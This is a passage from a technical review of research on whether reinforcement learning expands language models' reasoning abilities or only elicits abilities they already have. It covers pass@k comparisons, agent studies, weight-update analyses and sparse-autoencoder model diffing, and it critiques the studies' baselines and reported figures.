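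"Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models" divides RL's gains into two kinds. In the first, RL compresses pass@k into pass@1, so the model solves on its first attempt a problem it used to solve once in many attempts. In the second, called capability gain, the model learns to solve problems it had not solved even with many attempts. The paper reports capability gain across model sizes, but attributes most of it to self-distillation, in which the model learns from correct responses it sampled itself.

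This is evidence of expansion in models larger than those in most pass@k comparisons. It also fits the argument that successes on some problems make others solvable through shared weights. But a gain at one value of k can disappear at a higher one, as ProRL's did on the dice problems.

Nath and colleagues then built Guide, a training method that adds a hint only when all of a problem's rollouts have failed. The model still has to write the whole solution. Suppose it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts without a hint and once in four with one. A group of eight rollouts has a 0.08% chance of containing a success without the hint and a 90% chance with it.

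The difficulty is that users won't supply the hint, so the update has to improve the policy's behaviour without it. Guide handles this by adjusting the importance sampling ratio, a weight that corrects for training on text sampled under different conditions. In its usual form, the weight for token yₜ of a response to question x with hint h is

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x,\, h,\, y_{<t})}$$

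The numerator is the current policy's probability for the token without the hint, and the denominator is the sampling policy's probability with it. At the start of an update, a token that the hint made ten times as likely gets a tenth of the usual weight, and a token that the hint didn't affect gets the full weight.

On models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, Guide improved average scores on mathematics benchmarks by up to 4% over ordinary GRPO. Because hints add outside information, the improvement doesn't show what a model can discover from rewards alone. It does suggest that a little help can give a model the first success that ordinary training needs.

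### A curriculum with a teacher

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models complete solutions to a few problems near the limit of what they could solve. They first had the model attempt each training problem 256 times and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took. They chose between 20 and 43 problems that the model had solved only late or not at all, and asked a teacher model to write structured solutions. They fine-tuned the model on those solutions and then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated this cycle three times, remeasuring the model's limit each time.

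The experiments used five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, tested on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. On average, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5. Contamination probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the two Qwen2.5 models improved by 10 and 19 points on AIME 2025, which is too recent for them to have memorised.

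A bigger problem is that the baseline scores look too low. The study reports that DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME 2024 problems with one attempt and only 16.7% with 256. Wu and colleagues found that a much smaller model, distilled from the original DeepSeek-R1, solved 31% with one attempt. Cai and colleagues also report 17.7% for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, where Karan and Du measured 49.8% with ordinary sampling. Scores this low suggest that the evaluation cut off long responses or failed to recognise many correct answers. If so, part of the curriculum's benefit may have come from teaching the models to finish before the cutoff or to present answers in a format the evaluation recognised.

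Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the pass@256 scores imply that 53 test problems were unsolved before training, but the problem-by-problem count is 86. This makes it hard to rely on the study's most striking figure, that 226 of 538 previously unsolved problems became solvable. For the trained Qwen2.5-7B, the same MATH500 score is labeled pass@1 in the main results and pass@2 in the detailed results, although the pass@256 scores match.

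Even with sound baselines, the experiment would not isolate the effect of RL. Cai and colleagues compare the starting model, ordinary GRPO and the full curriculum, but not a model that received only the teacher's solutions. A few dozen solutions can have a large effect, as experiments with password-locked models showed, either by teaching the model a new method or by bringing out one it already had.

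### Mazes the starting model never solved

The largest gap at a high number of attempts comes from a visual task. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025) gave the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct pictures of mazes and asked for the moves from start to goal. (This Shen is not the first author of the chess study.) They trained it with GRPO on 4,700 mazes with paths of up to five moves and tested it on new mazes with paths of up to ten. Because a program generates the mazes, the model is unlikely to have memorised the test answers.

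The table gives the percentage of mazes solved at each path length.

| Moves | Start, one attempt | RL, one attempt | Start, 1,024 attempts | RL, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.3 | 74.8 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 61.1 | 69 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 27.9 | 32 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 29.9 | 17 | 100 |
| 5 | 0 | 7.6 | 0 | 100 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 41 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 14 |
| 8 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

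The starting model failed every five-move maze in 1,024 attempts, and the trained model solved them all. Shen and colleagues take this as decisive evidence that RL created behaviour the starting model lacked.

The starting model, however, does worse than random guessing. Each move is up, down, left or right, so a program that knew the path length and guessed at random would find a given five-move path once in 1,024 attempts on average. It would solve about 63% of the five-move mazes within 1,024 attempts. Even if it first picked a length at random from one to ten, it would solve about 10%. The starting model solves none, perhaps because it keeps repeating the same wrong paths or writes them in the wrong format. A better prompt or more varied sampling might have let it solve some without any training.

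If the number of moves is known, random guessing would solve about 22% of six-move mazes and 6% of seven-move mazes within 1,024 attempts, while the trained model solved 41% and 14%. Relative to chance, the model did much better on five-move mazes with one attempt, solving 7.6% when guessing would solve 0.1%. RL clearly taught the model to use the picture, but the 0% baseline makes the answers seem harder to reach than they were.

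The reward also gave more information than a check of the final answer. A wrong path earned credit for every correct move before the first mistake. Leaving aside a multiplier for the number of turns, a full five-move solution scored 1.0 and a path with only its first three moves right scored 0.3. This lets a learner find the moves one at a time, at about four guesses each, instead of searching all 1,024 paths. The result is therefore good evidence for RL with partial credit, but weaker evidence for the usual RLVR.

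Shen and colleagues found some transfer to real maps. On hiking-trail maps, the starting model's routes scored 2.29 and the trained model's scored 1.47, where 1.0 is the shortest possible route. On long questions about transit maps, accuracy rose only from 6.0% to 7.5%. These are averages, so they don't show whether the starting model could have found the same routes with more attempts.

### Why agents may be different

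In most tests so far, the prompt contains everything the model will learn about the problem, so even a thousand attempts all rely on the same information. An agent can learn things that were not in the prompt by taking actions such as running a search or a program.

If a task requires a random six-digit number stored in a file, an agent that doesn't open the file has a 0.1% chance of guessing the number in 1,000 attempts, while one that opens it needs one attempt. Later actions can also depend on earlier results. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent may have to search for the film to learn the director's name, then search for that name.

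The starting model can use the same tools, so access to tools doesn't by itself give RL an advantage. RL might add the habit of using them well, and a fair comparison has to give both models the same number of actions. Repeated attempts are also less realistic for agents. A thousand attempts at a task with hundreds of actions can be very expensive, and some actions, such as sending a message, can't be undone before the next attempt.

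### Counting attempts and rounds separately

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) proposed Pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds when each may include at most T rounds of interaction. To estimate it for a problem, they ran n attempts with the T-round limit, counted the successes, and applied the ordinary pass@k estimator.

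If four of 64 attempts succeed with two rounds of searching, Pass@(1,2) is about 6% and Pass@(8,2) is about 42%. If none of 64 attempts succeeds without searching, the estimate of Pass@(k,0) is zero for every k up to 64. When T = 0, the measure is ordinary pass@k.

Zhai and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two versions they trained on the same 200 questions from HotPotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one passage. They trained one version with SFT on 200 expert search sequences, built from the dataset's notes on which passages matter. They trained the other with GRPO for 1,000 steps, rewarding only a correct final answer. For each question, the agent searched ten paragraphs, two of them relevant.

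They tested three kinds of problem, with 100 of each. Comparison questions need two searches that the agent can plan from the start. Bridge questions, like the one about the director, need a second search that depends on the first result. The agent could not search when solving the mathematics problems, which were not part of the training. The table shows how many problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds for the two kinds of search question.

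| Problems | Start | SFT | RL | Gained by RL | Lost by RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

RL increased coverage on both kinds of search question and left it unchanged on mathematics. On bridge questions, the starting model led with one attempt, at 36.3% to 33.5%, but the RL-trained model overtook it at about four attempts and led by four percentage points at 64. Yue and colleagues found the reverse, with the starting model overtaking the RL-trained model as attempts increased. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expands what agents can do on tasks that require searches in sequence.

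The numbers are too small to support that firmly. If each of the six bridge questions whose outcome changed had been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, at least five would have been gains about 11% of the time. After 64 failures, a question's success rate could still be as high as 4.6%, so the gains may disappear within a few hundred attempts. Zhai and colleagues describe the gained problems as unsolvable by the starting model at any sampling budget, but their test cannot show this. The unchanged mathematics score is little evidence about RLVR in mathematics, since this run didn't train on mathematics.

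The difference between RL and SFT is more convincing. Of the ten bridge questions that only one of the two methods solved, RL solved nine. If each method were equally likely to be the one that solved each question, RL would solve at least nine about 1% of the time. SFT solved three bridge questions that the starting model did not, but failed seven that the starting model had solved.

A likely reason is that SFT narrowed how the agent searched. Over 64 attempts at a bridge question, the starting model used an average of 40 different search sequences and the RL model 46, but the SFT model used only 15. In mathematics, however, Wu and colleagues found that SFT expanded coverage more than RL did. Their demonstrations were a large dataset of worked solutions, while the 200 search sequences used here were built from annotations and probably resembled one another. Whether SFT or RL does better may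 depend mostly on the quality and variety of the demonstrations.

RL's advantage came from making the existing two-search approach lead to a correct answer more often, not from the extra rounds. For both the starting model and the RL model, coverage of bridge questions had nearly levelled off at two rounds. Under the starting model, the RL model's search queries had a perplexity of 2.1 and its written reasoning had a perplexity of 3.1, which suggests that RL changed how the model used the retrieved passages more than how it searched. An attempt to separate the two effects by combining one model's searches with the other's reasoning produced differences of less than two points, well within the noise.

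Zhai and colleagues think the gain came from reweighting strategies the starting model already had. If so, the process that the sharpening claim describes can also increase an agent's coverage within 64 attempts. A version with a bonus for retrieving new combinations of passages did no better, gaining four bridge questions and losing three.

### What frontier systems can show

The leading models of late 2026 complete far longer tasks and solve far harder mathematics than those of two years earlier, and developers have put much more computing into RL over the same period. But comparing releases cannot isolate the effect of RL, because each new release can also change the pretraining data, the size of the model, its tools and the amount of computing it uses per answer. These gains therefore do not provide the large-scale proof of expansion that the small studies lack.

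To isolate the effect of RL, testers would need the checkpoint from just before RL began. They would have to give both versions of the model the same problems, tools, number of attempts, and limits on tokens and rounds. They would also need to know what the model was trained on, so they could check that the data didn't include the test problems and judge whether a strategy had appeared in SFT examples or a teacher's solutions.

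OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish benchmark scores and safety reports for their leading models, but they don't generally release the checkpoints from before RL. Their descriptions of training data are usually too broad to show which tasks the RL included or how many rollouts it used. Outsiders therefore can't run the test that Yue and colleagues ran on small open models.

Developers of open models provide more of what testers need. DeepSeek released the weights of both DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero, and Guo and colleagues described in some detail the RL run that turned the first into the second. Making 1,024 attempts at each of 30 competition problems, at 10,000 tokens per attempt, would take about 300 million tokens per model, which a well-funded research group could afford. This test would extend the mathematics comparison to a much larger model, though one well behind the 2026 frontier.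 For newer open models distilled from several RL-trained teachers, testers would also need the teachers' checkpoints.

A fair before-and-after test is also harder to design for agents. A base model may not know how to call a tool or when to stop, so it could fail every attempt for trivial reasons. Light fine-tuning would fix that, but the examples would have to show the format without showing how to solve the tasks. Otherwise, the fine-tuning could teach the starting model strategies it didn't already have.

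Even without these materials, the finished system's results support a few conclusions. If a model solves a mathematical problem that nobody had solved before, it cannot have copied the complete solution from its training data. The solution is evidence that the model combined ideas in a new way, but it doesn't show whether RL was responsible or how often the model before RL would have found the same proof. Success on long tasks is even weaker evidence of a new strategy, because a model can succeed by performing the same kinds of steps slightly more reliably, as in the example of 200 decisions.

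RL probably still expands what frontier agents can do within a practical number of attempts. Their developers train them on long tasks that a model before RL would seldom complete, and few users can afford hundreds of attempts. The small studies found gains under similar conditions, when the starting model had most of the necessary skills but rarely combined them. Only the developers can currently test whether the model before RL would match a frontier agent if given thousands of attempts.

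## What training changes in the weights

When a developer releases a model's weights from before and after RL, anyone can subtract one set from the other to see what training changed. The differences are usually very small, and some researchers take this as a sign that RL mostly strengthens what the model could already do.

### Count, distance and rank

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. If W₀ is a matrix before training and W₁ is the same matrix afterwards, the update is ΔW = W₁ − W₀. Researchers measure how many entries of ΔW differ from zero, how large ΔW is compared with W₀, and its rank, which is the number of independent directions in which it can change the output.

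An update can change many weights and still have a low rank, or change few and have a high one:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A changes all four weights but has rank 1. It doubles the sum of the two inputs and adds the result to both outputs, so it always moves the output along the direction (1, 1). B changes only two weights but has rank 2, because it can move each output separately.

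Singular value decomposition splits any update into rank-1 pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each piece takes the input's component along vᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value σᵢ, and moves the output by that amount along uᵢ. The singular value is therefore the piece's strength, and the pieces are listed from strongest to weakest. B has singular values 3 and 1. Its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is √10 ≈ 3.16. The first piece alone has norm 3, which is 95% of the full norm.

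### How many weights move

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released checkpoints from before and after RL, counting a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Depending on the model, 68.5% to 96% of weights were unchanged, including 86% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero despite its long training run. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), only 6% to 15% were unchanged. RL changed some weights in nearly every matrix, and in the four models for which the paper calculated the rank of the updates, it was over 99% of the maximum possible.

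They then repeated the training from the starting model, freezing every weight that the original run had left unchanged. In one test, the new model scored 72.2% on MATH500, compared with 69.8% for the original run, so training apparently didn't need the frozen weights.

Much of this sparsity comes from the way computers store the weights. Most training programs run the model in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight at one of these values has to move by about 0.00006 before it rounds to the next. Adam, the usual optimizer, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. At a typical RL learning rate of 0.000003, the weight would need about 20 steps in the same direction before its bfloat16 value changed.

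*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. Training programs commonly keep a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, where small changes accumulate. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, more than 99.4% of the 32-bit weights changed at each step, but fewer than 1% of the bfloat16 weights did.

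*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the count with a test that allows for the spacing of bfloat16 values. It found that 36% to 92% of weights stayed the same after RL, compared with 0.6% to 19% after SFT. The lowest RL figures came from two versions of ProRL, in which more than 60% of the stored weights changed. The apparent sparsity also largely disappeared at a higher learning rate. Only a minority of weights visibly change in many RL runs, but not in all of them.

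RL changes fewer weights than SFT does, and *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) found the same contrast in agents, but rewards may not be the cause. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own correct responses, 91.2% of its weights stayed the same. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, left only about 7% unchanged when the responses were unlike the model's own. They conclude that updates are sparse mainly when the training text resembles what the model already writes. The optimizer also matters. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports that plain gradient descent produces even sparser RL updates than Adam.

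### Where the changes fall

Zhu and colleagues also compared five RL runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. In one middle layer, two runs typically had about 58% of their changed weights in common, compared with about 43% expected by chance. (The percentage is the number of weights that both runs changed, divided by the number that either changed.)

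RL's changes also tended to miss the principal weights, which SFT tends to change. These are the largest entries in a pretrained matrix after it is reduced to its strongest singular directions. Zhu and colleagues propose that RL misses them because each step keeps the policy close to its current behaviour, and the structure of the pretrained network then steers the step away from directions in which small changes have large effects.

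Rounding could produce part of this pattern without such steering. Principal weights tend to be large, and a large weight has to move further before its bfloat16 value changes. Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding only amplifies an existing tendency. To test this, they rotated the matrices in some layers without changing the model's outputs. The overlap between runs fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere. But rotation mixes the entries of a matrix, so the positions of the changes would stop matching even if training had the same effect on the model's behaviour.

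In another test, RL could change only non-principal or small weights, about 70% of the total. This run stayed close to ordinary RL and reached similar accuracy, while a run limited to the principal half learned more slowly. These results are useful evidence about which weights a trainer can freeze, but they don't distinguish between the two explanations, since rounding hides more of the small steps in the principal half.

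### One direction on a nearly straight path

In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the weight update a model needs to match the fully trained model's accuracy. They kept only the strongest singular direction of each matrix's update, rescaled it to the norm of the full update and added it to the starting model. Across models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the modified models averaged 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy.

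This is compatible with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that the updates have nearly full rank. Rank counts every direction, however weak, so a little random noise is enough to give an update full rank even if one direction accounts for most of its effect.

The rescaling makes the result harder to interpret. In a model trained with DAPO, the strongest direction had only 19.3% of the update's norm, so rescaling it to the full norm made it about five times as strong. The experiment shows that one amplified direction can replace the whole update, but not that this direction produced the whole gain in the original model.

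Cai and colleagues also report that the method fails for SFT and distillation, where the strongest direction recovered only 2.5% and 1.5% of the trained model's accuracy on MATH500. These scores are far below what the starting models can do. Karan and Du measured 49.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the starting model in the distillation test. The updates had average norms of about 11 for SFT and 21 for distillation, compared with 0.01 for RL. Concentrating such a large update in a single direction probably broke the models, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether SFT's useful changes are also concentrated.

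Later studies also find a dominant direction, but its share depends on the training method. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) reports that the share grows early in training and is larger when the trainer uses a low-rank adapter, a small trainable addition that limits the number of directions. In *The Weight of Silence* (2026), which used such an adapter to apply RL to chess, one direction accounted for 89% of the squared norm of the largest weight change, compared with about 4% for Cai and colleagues' DAPO model.

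Cai and colleagues found that the strongest direction also changes almost linearly during training, so they could extrapolate it from early checkpoints. After 40% of a DAPO run on Qwen3-8B-Base, the model averaged 46.3% on six benchmarks. Extrapolation raised this to 53.3%, close to the finished run's 53.4%. With only the first 10% of the run, extrapolation reached 46.5%.

*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the weights followed nearly straight paths in 13 settings. In one of them, a straight line explained at least 70% of the variation for more than 70% of the weights, while for supervised fine-tuning it typically explained about 40%. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) likewise fits a line to the strongest direction of weight change and discards the rest as noise. But the weights do not always move at a constant speed. In *PRISM* (2026),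 most of the movement in 960-step runs came in the first 200 to 400 steps, so extrapolating linearly from the early checkpoints would overshoot.

A straight path through the weights can still produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose training steadily raises the probability of each decision in the 200-decision example from 0.95 to 0.99. Halfway through, at 0.97, the whole solution succeeds 0.23% of the time, compared with 13% by the end. A forecaster could predict the weights accurately and still not expect the model to start solving the problem.

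### How few trainable numbers are enough

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a matrix W and trains only a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + \gamma B A$$

Here γ is a fixed scale. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so the update has only one singular direction. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this reduces the number of trainable values from 16.8 million to 8,192.

*LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning. In RL on school and competition mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-1 LoRA adapter with only about 3 million parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion of the model's parameters. In larger runs on Qwen3-8B-Base, the LoRA models also learned to write longer reasoning, with backtracking and checking. In SFT, by contrast, low-rank adapters ran out of capacity on large datasets.

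*Structure Over Scale* (2026) found a similar result for Qwen3-8B, which scored 79.3% at rank 1 and 77.3% at rank 32. But at rank 128 it scored only 4.7%. These runs used one random seed and a fixed training recipe, so the drop probably reflects unstable training. Thinking Machines, which chose the best learning rate for each rank, found that adapters of different sizes learned almost identically.

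*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by adjusting only 3,984 numbers. Training so few numbers makes it possible to prove a meaningful limit on how much worse the model does on new problems than on its training problems. But the numbers adjust directions that the method computes from the pretrained weights, so they have no meaning without the billions of frozen parameters.

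### One bit per rollout

Thinking Machines expected small adapters to be enough because the reward carries so little information. If a model succeeds with probability s, the average information in a reward of 0 or 1 is

$$H(s) = -s \log_2 s - (1-s)\log_2(1-s)$$

A pass/fail reward carries up to one bit of information at a success rate of 50%, but only 0.08 bits at 1%. One run that trained an adapter with 3 million parameters used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, so its rewards carried at most 320,000 bits, far fewer than the adapter could store. By the same count, R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes.

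If the computation is exactly repeatable, someone with the starting model, the questions, the training program and its random seed could rebuild the trained model from a list of the rewards, without the verifier. With binary rewards, a run with n rollouts has 2ⁿ possible lists, so it can end in at most 2ⁿ different models.

RL therefore can't teach a model much information that only the verifier contains. A random 100-digit code contains about 332 bits, so learning it from right-or-wrong rewards takes more than 330 rollouts even in the best case. In practice it would take far more, because almost every guess would fail and reveal almost nothing. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured how much adapters stored about their particular training examples. At the same accuracy, adapters trained with GRPO stored about 57 bits and those trained with SFT stored about 193.

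The argument doesn't limit how complex the resulting behaviour can be. A reward selects among rollouts the model has already written, each of which may contain thousands of tokens. Picking one program out of eight takes three bits, however long the programs are. The model then samples new rollouts from the changed policy, and later rewards select among those. AlphaGo Zero's only outside information was the rules of Go and the result of each game, yet it learned complex strategies through a great deal of computation.

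A new strategy can also take very few bits to describe to a model that already knows its parts. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' 20-letter grammar, about 17 bits can specify the macro "bae becomes a". A few hundred thousand bits could specify many such combinations.

### Does a small update mean elicitation?

*What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) compares how far each stage of training moved the weights, as a fraction of their norm. Long stretches of pretraining moved them by about 0.37, SFT by about 0.15, and RL by about 0.001. The paper also calculates each update's leverage, which is how many times as much it changes the model's next-token probabilities as a random update of the same size. Leverage was about 1 for pretraining, 5 for SFT, and 400 to 1,500 for RL.

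RL's update therefore has a much larger effect than its size suggests, but it still changed predictions on ordinary text far less than SFT's did. For small updates, the effect grows with the square of the distance the weights move. SFT moved the weights about 150 times as far as RL, so at equal leverage its effect would be more than 20,000 times as large. RL's leverage was only about 130 times higher, which is too little to close that gap. The comparison is rough, because the squared relationship is less accurate for an update as large as SFT's. Even a small average change in predictions can still redirect a whole solution, since one early token affects everything the model writes after it.

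A large change in the weights can leave behaviour exactly the same. Reordering the neurons in a layer and moving their connections with them changes most of the weights in the affected matrices but none of the outputs. Updates of nearly the same size can also have different results. *PRISM* found that RL from two different starting points produced nearly identical update sizes and sparsity but different performance.

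The direction of an update doesn't show whether a model has learned a new procedure either. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev et al., 2026) reports that a version of GRPO trained on existing solutions added a large component at right angles to the SFT update. That component could be a new procedure or another way of triggering an old one. Similarly, a small update might activate a complete procedure the model already had, or connect two procedures that had never worked together.

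A better test is to try to get the same performance from the starting model without training it. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) did this with Olmo-3-7B on MATH500. The base model solved 41.7% of problems in one attempt, and the RL model solved 75.1%. After RL, 99% of the model's rollouts had "Okay" after the first blank line. Making the base model begin with this cue raised its score to 77.7%. Giving the RL model an opening written by the base model lowered its score to 43.7%. The strongest directions in the RL update also corresponded to words related to the cue.

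On MATH500, RL seems mainly to have taught this model to start its answers in a way that led into reasoning it could already do. But the benchmark is a favourable case for elicitation, because base models can solve most of its problems with repeated attempts.

A stronger test would use a task on which RL clearly expanded what the model could solve, such as the grammar or the logic circuits. If RL only elicited the macros, some short cue that doesn't show a macro should make the starting model write them. If RL built them, the trained model should keep using them even when continuing an opening written by the starting model. Failing to find such a cue would be weaker evidence than finding one, because a working cue might be very hard to guess. No published study appears to have run both tests on such a task.

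## What training changes in the model's internal features

For every token, each layer of a model computes a list of numbers, called activations, that depend on the model's weights and the input. To find what RL changed, researchers give the same text to a model before and after RL and compare the activations, which they call model diffing. Several recent studies of this kind conclude that RL mainly makes a model use abilities it already had, but some of their methods would give that result even if RL had added new ones.

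### From activations to features

A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters represents each token at each layer with 1,536 numbers. A single number seldom means anything, because the model spreads many concepts over the same numbers. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of these numbers that correspond to something recognisable, such as an arithmetic sign or the start of a new step.

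A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns such directions from examples. It takes in one token's activations and puts out a short list of features with a strength for each. It then uses the list to rebuild the original activations, and its training makes that copy as accurate as possible. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, used this version:

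$$z = \text{TopK}_{32}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here x is the activation vector, z holds the strengths of 12,288 features, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. TopK keeps the 32 largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. A person or another language model names a feature by reading the texts on which that feature is strongest.

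Steering tests whether a direction affects behaviour. While the model writes, a program multiplies the direction by a chosen strength and adds the result to the activations at one layer, which changes the text. Ablation, the opposite test, removes a feature's contribution.

### Sorting features before and after training

Training a separate SAE on each of two checkpoints and comparing their features is an unreliable way to find what changed in the model. Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features just because they started from different random values. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which large SAEs shared only about 30% of their features for this reason. With so little overlap, most features would look new even if the model had not changed.

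One solution is to fit a single dictionary of features to all the checkpoints together. Each feature then has the same direction throughout, and only its average strength can change. The other solution is a crosscoder, which takes in both models' activations for the same token and puts out one list of feature strengths for the pair. It learns two directions for each feature, one for rebuilding each model's activations. The lengths of these directions show how much the feature contributes to each model:

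$$r_k = \frac{\|d_k^{\text{after}}\|}{\|d_k^{\text{before}}\| + \|d_k^{\text{after}}\|}$$

| Type of feature | In a single dictionary | In a crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | About the same average strength | r near 0.5 |
| Strengthened | Stronger after training | r somewhat above 0.5 |
| Weakened | Weaker after training | r somewhat below 0.5 |
| Apparently new | Active only after training | r near 1 |

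The last row includes "apparently" because a feature can also look new if the text used for the comparison never activated it in the starting model, or if the dictionary is wrong.

### Steering a model into the right format

Du and colleagues used their single-dictionary method, Fixed-SAE Track, to follow an already instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, across 13 checkpoints during 600 steps of GRPO on mathematics. Only about ten features changed much. Features for arithmetic signs, the edges of formulas and breaks between steps grew stronger, while features for the people, objects and units in a problem grew weaker. The largest change at layer 27, near the output, was more than four times the largest at layer 6.

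They then added the directions of the strengthened features to the starting model and graded its answers in three ways. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| Starting model, steered | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| After RL | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

The paper's best-known claim is that steering recovers around 80% of RL's gain, but it is unclear where that number comes from, because the steered model did slightly better than the RL model in these results. More importantly, much of the gain seems to come from putting answers in the format the grader expects. The confidence intervals are consistent with a test of 120 problems, which would mean that RL raised the number of correct answers in any format from 33 to 37. In one example, the starting model correctly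 works out that the answer is 7 but leaves out the tags that the grader looks for. After RL, it does almost the same arithmetic and adds the tags.

The steering result is good evidence that a few directions control answer format, but weak evidence about reasoning. Du and colleagues found signs that the change in reasoning is different. When they continued training for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, accuracy counting correct answers in any format reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the starting model. They also identified a set of features that the model uses for arithmetic. Removing these features from the RL model lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%, but forcing them on in the starting model recovered only about 6 of the 34 percentage points that RL had added in that test.

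### Could the dictionary have shown a new feature?

An SAE fitted only to the starting model learns the directions that model uses. If RL created a new direction, the SAE would represent it as a mixture of old features or omit it from the reconstruction, and researchers would see nothing new. Fixed-SAE Track avoids this by fitting the SAE to activations from all 13 checkpoints, including 12 from after RL began. A direction that appears only during RL can therefore get its own feature.

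This means the method can find a new feature, but it could also miss one. The copies miss 52% of the variance in the starting model's activations and 54% in the final model's, and a new feature could be in the missing part. Du and colleagues also took their training examples from the last token of each prompt, before the model had written any of its solution, so a feature that matters only halfway through a solution might never have occurred in them. They announce a synthetic test, with new features known in advance, that could show whether the method detects them, but they report no results from it. Their failure to find new features is therefore weak evidence that RL created none.

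### Supervised training leaves more features of its own

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared RL with SFT using a crosscoder that reads three models at once. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 47,000 mathematics problems and another with SFT on a larger model's correct solutions to problems from the same set. They did the same with Qwen2.5-7B. For each feature, the crosscoder learns one direction per model and assigns the feature mostly to the model with the longest direction.

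In every comparison, the models shared most of their features. SFT produced many features found almost only in the SFT model, while RL produced far fewer of its own. This is consistent with RL changing the weights much less than SFT does. But the crosscoders were trained half on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and half on general text. None of that text came from the RL models, so features that those models use mainly in their own solutions could easily be missing.

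Shi and colleagues also found that RL's most distinctive features kept changing during training, while SFT's settled early. They trained a separate crosscoder for each of five checkpoints and compared the 50 most distinctive features. They note elsewhere that the same feature number need not refer to the same feature in different crosscoders, and they describe no step for matching them. SFT's features did persist under the same procedure, so the contrast may be partly real. Still, RL's distinctive features are only slightly distinctive, which makes their ranking more likely to change by chance.

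The RL models, trained only on mathematics, also improved on many questions about science, medicine and common sense. To explain this, Shi and colleagues took the questions that the RL model got right and the base model got wrong, and looked for features that were stronger in the RL model on all five benchmarks. They found 50 in the smaller model and 16 in the larger. Switching these features off made the RL models get between 14% and 46% of these questions wrong, depending on the benchmark. Forcing them on in the base models corrected between 12.5% and 56% of the wrong answers.

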